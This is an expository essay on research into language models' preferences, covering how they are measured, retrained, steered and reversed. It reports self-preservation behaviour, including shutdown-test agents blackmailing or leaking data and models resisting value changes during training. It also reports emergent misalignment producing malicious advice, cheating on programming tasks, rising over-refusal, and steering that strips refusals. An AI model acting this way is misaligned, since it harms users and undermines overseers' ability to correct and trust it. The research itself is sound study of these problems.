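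A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill has to weigh the harm of missing an illness against the harm of a false alarm. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out how language models weigh these harms and whether the models can report this weighting accurately. They used cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. For each case, the model gave the probability that the patient had a particular condition. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

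The expected costs are

diagnosing: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm;

ruling out: p × cost of a missed illness;

deferring: a fixed cost.

If a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5, the best decision is to rule out the illness when p is 0.1, defer when p is 0.3 and diagnose it when p is 0.6. Different costs would shift the values of p at which the best decision changes. Yamin and colleagues could therefore estimate, from many decisions, the costs that best explained a model's behaviour, again using a random utility model. They also asked each model what costs it would use.

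The table shows how often a model made the best decision under each set of costs. For the last column, the decision prompt included the probability the model had given earlier, and the researchers estimated the costs again.

| Model | Costs it reported | Costs estimated from its decisions | Estimated costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
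| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The estimated costs had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions. Even so, reported costs that match only a quarter to three-fifths of decisions are a poor guide to what a model will do. The models often exaggerated how much weight they gave to missed illnesses. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, their decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

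The last column shows a less obvious problem. The added probability was the model's own estimate, so adding it should not have affected a model that already used that estimate to decide. But the models deferred less often, and the costs that explained their decisions changed substantially. A utility function fitted the decisions well under each prompt, but the two functions differed. People are inconsistent in much the same way when they price bets and when they choose between them.

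The gap between answers and behaviour also appears in games where a model's payoff depends on another player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in simple one-off choices than in the games. But such gaps may partly result from poor measures. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that earlier studies tried to predict behaviour from broad personality traits, which predict specific actions only weakly even in people. It instead asks models whether they intend to do the specific thing being tested.

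### Where the answers come from

Mazeika and colleagues believe that the larger models have internal value systems that guide their decisions. The strongest evidence is that the same utilities help predict both choices between gambles and answers to open questions, and that probes can find them in the models' activity. The refusals that Slama and colleagues observed also support this view, since nobody had asked those models to choose between options.

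Zhou and Ackerman conclude, more sceptically, that the method isn't finding the kind of desires that motivate people and animals. On this view, the fitted function describes a regularity in how models answer one kind of question. The best evidence for this view is that the quality of the models' writing didn't change, along with the different weights that models give to other players' payoffs in games. But the narrowest version of the view can't be right, because models' preferences also predict their advice and refusals. An agent can also rank outcomes without working harder for the ones it prefers, just as a wine critic may rank a hundred bottles consistently but write no better when paid with a bottle of his favourite.

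The preferences might instead belong to a character that the model has learned to play. Mazeika and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this themselves. GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or placed the questions after long passages of computer code. But when they told a model to answer as a particular politician, its utilities changed a lot. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. So one network can produce several coherent utility functions, and the ordinary assistant's may be the one that appears when nobody asks for another. The better work from "world-class" writers and the worse work for harmful causes also fit this account.

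Tedium aversion fits it less well. Companies train assistants to be helpful, and many users want help with the kind of dull work that the models avoided. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that some preferences emerged without anyone intending them. However, they had no access to the models from before assistant training, so they can't say when the preferences appeared. A character can also have traits that its designers didn't choose. People complain about tedious work in much of the text that models learn from, and the assistant may have acquired the same attitude. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training text also explains why more capable models from different companies have more similar utilities.

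Researchers could test whether a preference belongs to the network or to the assistant character it plays by having one network choose between tedious and creative tasks as several different characters. The preference would seem to belong to the network if it avoided tedious tasks even as a contented filing clerk, and to the assistant if the clerk was happy to do a tedious task such as sorting 160 words.

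For now, the character account explains the most results, if it allows for unintended traits. It also affects what counts as an edit, because an instruction to answer as a politician replaces most of the fitted utility function without changing any weights, and the old function returns when the instruction is deleted. To make a change that lasts without an instruction, Mazeika and colleagues had to retrain a model, using the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly.

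## Retraining a language model's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to give it the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights. Real assemblies are made up of members of the public chosen by lot to represent the whole population, and the researchers hoped that copying one would make the model less politically biased.

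### Six votes on every question

The researchers selected 12,746 of the 69,378 possible pairs of 373 outcomes. For each pair, they used census data to create profiles of six Americans, including age, occupation, income and home state, and randomly made each person a Democrat or a Republican. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, then voted on the pair as each of the six.

The votes set the target for the training. If four of the six preferred outcome A to outcome B, the target p was 2/3, and the training changed Llama-3.1-8B's weights to reduce

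−p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model answers A and B. This quantity is smallest when P(A) equals p. It would be 0.84 if the model chose A 90 per cent of the time, compared with 0.64 if the model matched the vote. A split vote means that the citizens disagreed with each other, but a single model can reproduce it only by varying its own answers. To protect the model's other abilities, the researchers also penalised changes in its internal activity when it processed ordinary requests.

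They kept back 2,550 of the questions for testing. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with the majority of the assembly on these questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The model had started fairly close to the assembly, and the training removed about two-thirds of the disagreement. A perfect score may have been impossible because six votes are a small sample. If 60 per cent of all the simulated citizens would prefer A, most of a panel of six will still prefer B 18 per cent of the time, and the panel will split evenly another 28 per cent of the time.

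No real citizens took part, and the simulated ones voted without discussing anything, although discussion is much of the point of a real assembly. The small model therefore learned a larger model's predictions of what various Americans would prefer. Those predictions may be inaccurate, but that has little bearing on whether the edit worked, since the same procedure could use real people's votes.

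### New pairs of familiar outcomes

The model hadn't trained on the test questions, so it must have done more than memorise answers. But Mazeika and colleagues used the same outcomes in the training and test questions. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model had usually seen both outcomes in a test question many times, paired with other outcomes. If it had learned that the assembly preferred A to B and B to C, it could work out that it should choose A over C. This is what we would expect if the training had changed a ranking. It doesn't show how the model would treat an outcome that never appeared in training. Testing that would require setting some outcomes aside before training.

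Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Llama-3.1-8B named the option with its highest fitted utility 36.6 per cent of the time before the training and 30.0 per cent afterwards. They conclude that the retrained model uses its utilities about as much as before.

The same figures could arise even if the training had not changed the model's open answers. Suppose the training changed the top-ranked option for 18 per cent of the open questions, but the model kept giving its old answers. If the old matches were spread evenly over the questions, the model would lose 18 per cent of them, and its score would fall from 36.6 to 30.0. The new preference transferred if the model's open answers switched to the new top option on the questions where the top option changed, but the overall percentages can't show whether they did.

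The retrained model was also less politically biased. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds, because the researchers measured political bias with forced choices too, this time between policies.

Training can change what a model picks without changing its internal activity to match. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a signal inside language models that seems to track whether things are going well. The researchers trained 50 models to pick a particular word from a list of four or five. Training raised the share of trials in which the signal was strongest on that word from 21 per cent, close to chance, to 36.2 per cent. In the remaining trials, the signal was still strongest on another word.

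### The same cheeses for different reasons

Two models can learn the same choices and still generalise differently. In 2026, a team led by Chloe Li in an Anthropic research programme demonstrated this with a method called model spec midtraining, which The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. Li's team added a training stage between the model's general training and its fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. In this stage, the model trained on invented memos, research reports and blog posts that discussed the spec and the reasons behind it.

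In one experiment, the team took two identical models and trained each on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One model's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's attributed them to affordability. The team then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese preferences. The first model went on to favour pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second came to prefer accessible products in unrelated areas such as art and fashion.

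The result fits Dietrich and List's model, in which an agent ranks options by whichever of their properties motivate it. Cream cheese is both more American and cheaper than Brie de Meaux, so the examples alone could not show which property mattered, but the documents did. A developer who tested only the models' choices between cheeses like these would have concluded that the models had the same preferences. Asking them to choose between an expensive American cheese and a cheap French one might have revealed the difference.

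The documents may have worked by changing the model's beliefs about the assistant. They describe what the assistant values, and a model that has learned to play the assistant could use this like any other information about a character. A person can learn what someone else values without coming to value it too. This distinction is much less clear for a model that plays a character, because its information about the character's values may be what produces the character's choices.

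The team found that the documents had to present the behaviour as a result of the value, not just mention both. Specs that gave reasons also generalised better than lists of rules. Models given only rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harmful behaviour, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rules were meant to prevent.

The method greatly reduced harmful behaviour in tests where an AI agent learns it is about to be shut down and could protect itself by blackmailing someone or leaking data. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54 to 7 per cent in the model Qwen3-32B and from 68 to 5 per cent in the earlier Qwen2.5-32B. An OpenAI method that trains models to reason through written safety rules left rates of 14 and 48 per cent, respectively. But Li's team studied only this one kind of harmful behaviour and did not test whether the effect survives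 reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that receive a high reward.

### Insecure code and malicious characters

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior elsewhere in ways nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

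Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of this behaviour than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer instead of bad examples to copy.

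As in the cheese experiment, the reason for the behaviour seems to matter more than the behaviour itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a computer security course. The model still learned to write insecure code, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters that a model learns to imitate from its training text. Making the assistant more like a malicious character may be an easy way for fine-tuning to produce bad advice. To look for this change inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into simpler components called features. They picked the 1,000 features that fine-tuning had strengthened most and added each one to the original model's activity. Ten of them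 strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. Adding the most powerful, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the retrained models behave better.

Later experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that fine-tuning in four unrelated areas drew on the same small group of directions in a model's activity, and that these directions existed before the fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

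Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of persona features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on invented questions and answers with the same content did. Training a model on stories about a villain may affect it differently from training it to answer as one.

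*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the effect needs a special explanation. It criticises earlier accounts for relying on complicated manipulations of a model's internal activity, and asks whether the original model already treats narrow and broad misbehaviour as similar. It also cites work by Soligo and colleagues arguing that broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment. If so, a developer who wants to change one preference has to counteract the training's tendency to change many.

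These experiments measured how often the models gave malicious answers, not how they ranked outcomes, so it is unclear whether the training gave them a new utility function. A model that is malicious in about a quarter of its answers might have one new but very noisy ranking, or it might switch between two characters, each with its own fairly consistent ranking. Researchers could check by fitting utilities separately to conversations in which the toxic persona feature is strong and those in which it is weak.

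### Spreading good behaviour on purpose

If bad behaviour spreads from one area to others, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested this at OpenAI by replacing 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with invented conversations on subjects such as health, law and education. They rewarded the model for showing fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independently developed evaluations, and significantly worse on three. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations brought no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, so the conversations alone do not explain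 the gains.

In the researchers' clearest test of transfer, the special conversations were all about health, and the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

Some of the improvement could come from caution. The version trained on all the subjects refused 23.9 per cent of the requests in the alignment evaluations, while the comparison model refused 13.2 per cent. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only requests that neither model refused, the specially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* notes that nobody had directly compared this approach with Anthropic's, which relies more on teaching a model the reasons for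 its values.

Developers can't easily predict which other values a kind of training will affect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 values one at a time and measured the effect on 66 values, all taken from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They scored each effect as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. A model that acted on a value in 60 per cent of test scenarios before training and 80 per cent afterwards would score 0.5, because it gained 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. A fall from 60 to 30 per cent would score −0.5.

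The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training the model on one would affect the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity when it acted on each value gave better predictions, with a correlation of up to 0.45. Even this leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a developer who trains for one value has to test many others afterwards.

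### Steering a model from inside

Wang and colleagues used activation steering when they added the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o's activity. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activity. For example, a researcher who wants shorter answers can give the model some prompts that ask for brief answers and others that lead to long ones, then subtract the average activity for the second set from the average for the first. The result is a direction that represents brevity. Adding it to the activity while the model is working should make answers shorter, and subtracting it should make them longer.

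Researchers can also strengthen or weaken the d already present in the activity. If the activity were just two numbers, (3, 4), and d were (1, 0), the activity would contain three units of d. Strengthening d by half would give (4.5, 4), and removing it would give (0, 4). Real models use thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. It is also simple enough for a developer to build into the weights, and the model then behaves as if someone were always steering it.

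Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built two such changes into the weights of five models. One shortened the models' answers, and the other nearly eliminated their refusals of harmful requests. The researchers then gave the models two kinds of ordinary further training, imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning from scores for their own answers.

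| Average of five models | Before steering | After steering | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

Both changes survived the reinforcement learning, but training on examples brought back most of the refusals. The two kinds of training used different data, so the table can't show that one method preserves the changes better than the other. About 0.1 per cent of the example answers were refusals, which seems to have been enough to bring refusals back. Few examples directly encouraged long answers, and brevity lasted better on average, although two of the five models lost most or all of it.

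On average, further training reversed only 0.4 per cent of the change in the weights, even though the refusals had partly returned. The models were apparently refusing through a different internal process. Just as Guala's Tony refused pepperoni pizza for a different reason each time, a model can produce the same behaviour through different internal activity. An engineer who checked only the weights would conclude that the edit was still in place, although users could see that much of its effect had gone.

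Brevity and refusal are ways of responding to a request, so these results do not directly show how long a steered preference between outcomes would last.

### What the model learned first

How well a preference persists also depends on what the model preferred before. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on answers to American opinion surveys. They used only questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer. They measured a model's preference by how often it gave one group's answer instead of the other's.

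The models exaggerated whatever imbalance the training data contained. The imbalance also carried over, more weakly, to questions that the training had not covered. The exaggeration remained when the researchers took account of the probabilities of all the answers, so the models' habit of giving the single most likely answer each time does not fully explain it. The exaggeration was much smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

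Some training methods were much better than others at removing an existing preference. When Llama-3.1-8B already favoured one party, training it further to imitate a balanced set of answers made it neutral, however strong the preference had been. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely, barely changed the preference when given the same balanced data. It removed a strong preference only when the data clearly favoured the other party.

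Liu, Xu and colleagues then tried to overturn the preferences of models that had been trained to similar positions in different ways. The table covers versions of Llama-3.1-8B that favoured Democratic answers after two rounds of training, and shows how often each method made them switch to the Republican answer.

| Preference after the first round | Prompt that demands the Republican answer | Steering towards Republican answers | Scaling back the last round of training | Further training on Republican answers |
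|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |

The models that had first favoured Republicans were the hardest to shift from their later Democratic preference with a prompt or with steering, so testing them only in conversation would have made that preference look the most secure. But they were the easiest to change by altering the weights. Scaling back the last round of training partly removes the most recent edit, so the older preference could be expected to return. Further training on Republican answers also worked better on these models, although it should have had no such advantage. After three rounds of training, it switched 83 per cent of their answers, compared with 28 per cent for models that had favoured Democrats at both the first and last stages.

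The models in each row may not have been equally Democratic, since the researchers grouped together all those that agreed with Democrats more than 60 per cent of the time. Weak preferences are probably easier to overturn, which could explain some of the results for models that started out neutral. Survey answers also may not always be preferences, because some questions are partly about facts.

A model's trained preferences can pass to other models trained on its answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues had their retrained models answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as school maths problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' survey answers shifted towards the retrained models' preferences, although none of the training questions asked for an opinion. A developer who trains one model on another's answers could therefore pass on an edit without knowing it.

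The beneficial traits may also make a model harder to change. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had not yet had reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning in general might provide the protection, whether or not it rewards good traits.

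### How models rate a change in their own values

An ideal agent with a fixed utility function would object to most of these edits. The larger language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested also tended to rate bigger reversals of their own preferences as worse. The size of a reversal is the gap between the two outcomes' utilities. If a kayak has a utility of 0.3 and a horse has a utility of −0.3, coming to prefer the horse is a reversal of 0.6. Coming to prefer an asteroid strike to a fall in poverty would be a much larger reversal.

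A model could give this pattern of answers without being attached to its own values. A future in which a widely used AI system prefers asteroid strikes to less poverty would be worse for everyone, and larger models may be better at recognising this. A fairer test would include reversals that most people would welcome, such as asking GPT-4o to rate a future in which it had stopped valuing lives in some countries more than lives in others. If it rated even that change badly, the answer would look more like a preference for keeping its values, whatever they are.

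These answers may also depend on what the model has learned to regard as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines models trained to identify with different things, including their exact weights, stored memories, long-term objective and stable preferences. In one scenario, a maintainer proposes to end one of these permanently while leaving the others alone, and the researchers measure how much the training changes the model's rate of rejection. A model that rejects the loss of its preferences but accepts new weights would have a narrower objection than one that rejects any change.

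These are all stated preferences about imaginary events, but in other experiments some models have acted to keep their values during training. A dislike of being changed needn't affect fine-tuning of the kind used for the assembly, because the developer supplies the right answers and training adjusts the weights to fit them, whatever the model would have chosen. It could matter more in reinforcement learning, where training depends on answers the model produces itself.

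### Wide effects that later training can undo

Fine-tuning can create a ranking of values as well as change one. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) gave two small Llama models dilemmas in which honesty conflicted with justice, justice with autonomy, or autonomy with honesty. At first the models mostly picked whichever option came first, so they had no ranking to edit. After fine-tuning, they chose the option that matched the intended value more than 98 per cent of the time. The researchers could then reverse a preference, such as honesty over justice, by subtracting part of the change that training had made to the weights.

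If a model prefers honesty to justice and justice to autonomy, a single utility function requires it to prefer honesty to autonomy. But combining the weight changes for two such preferences did not reliably produce the third. The method of adding and subtracting weights may be at fault, since the researchers did not train one model on all the values together. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn several preferences without placing the outcomes on one scale.

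The assembly's votes might not fit a single ranking either. A different panel voted on each pair, and even one panel's majority votes can form a cycle, as the hiring committee's did. The votes must have followed some fairly regular pattern, since Llama-3.1-8B learned to match 90.6 per cent of them on new pairs. But after the training, the utilities fitted to the model matched under a third of its answers to open questions, so the evidence supports a new utility function only for forced choices.

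How specific an edit is depends on whether the model learns the intended reason along with the intended behaviour. Training on the insecure code for the security course is the closest thing to a precise edit here, since the model learned to write insecure code and largely avoided becoming malicious. Mazeika and colleagues penalised changes in the model's activity to protect its general abilities, which is different from checking that its other preferences stayed the same.

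Fine-tuning on one kind of choice often affects other kinds. Training about cheese changed opinions on policy, and training about health reduced cheating in programming. This is strong evidence of transfer, although most of these experiments measured a model's answers rather than choices that had consequences for it. The assembly experiment is weaker evidence, because the new preferences appeared clearly only in the kind of question used in training.

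A retrained model keeps its new preferences without a prompt or further intervention, but developers and users often train models again, which can undo the change. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. Further training could remove an intended edit as easily as a mistaken one, and the developer would notice only by testing the model's choices again.
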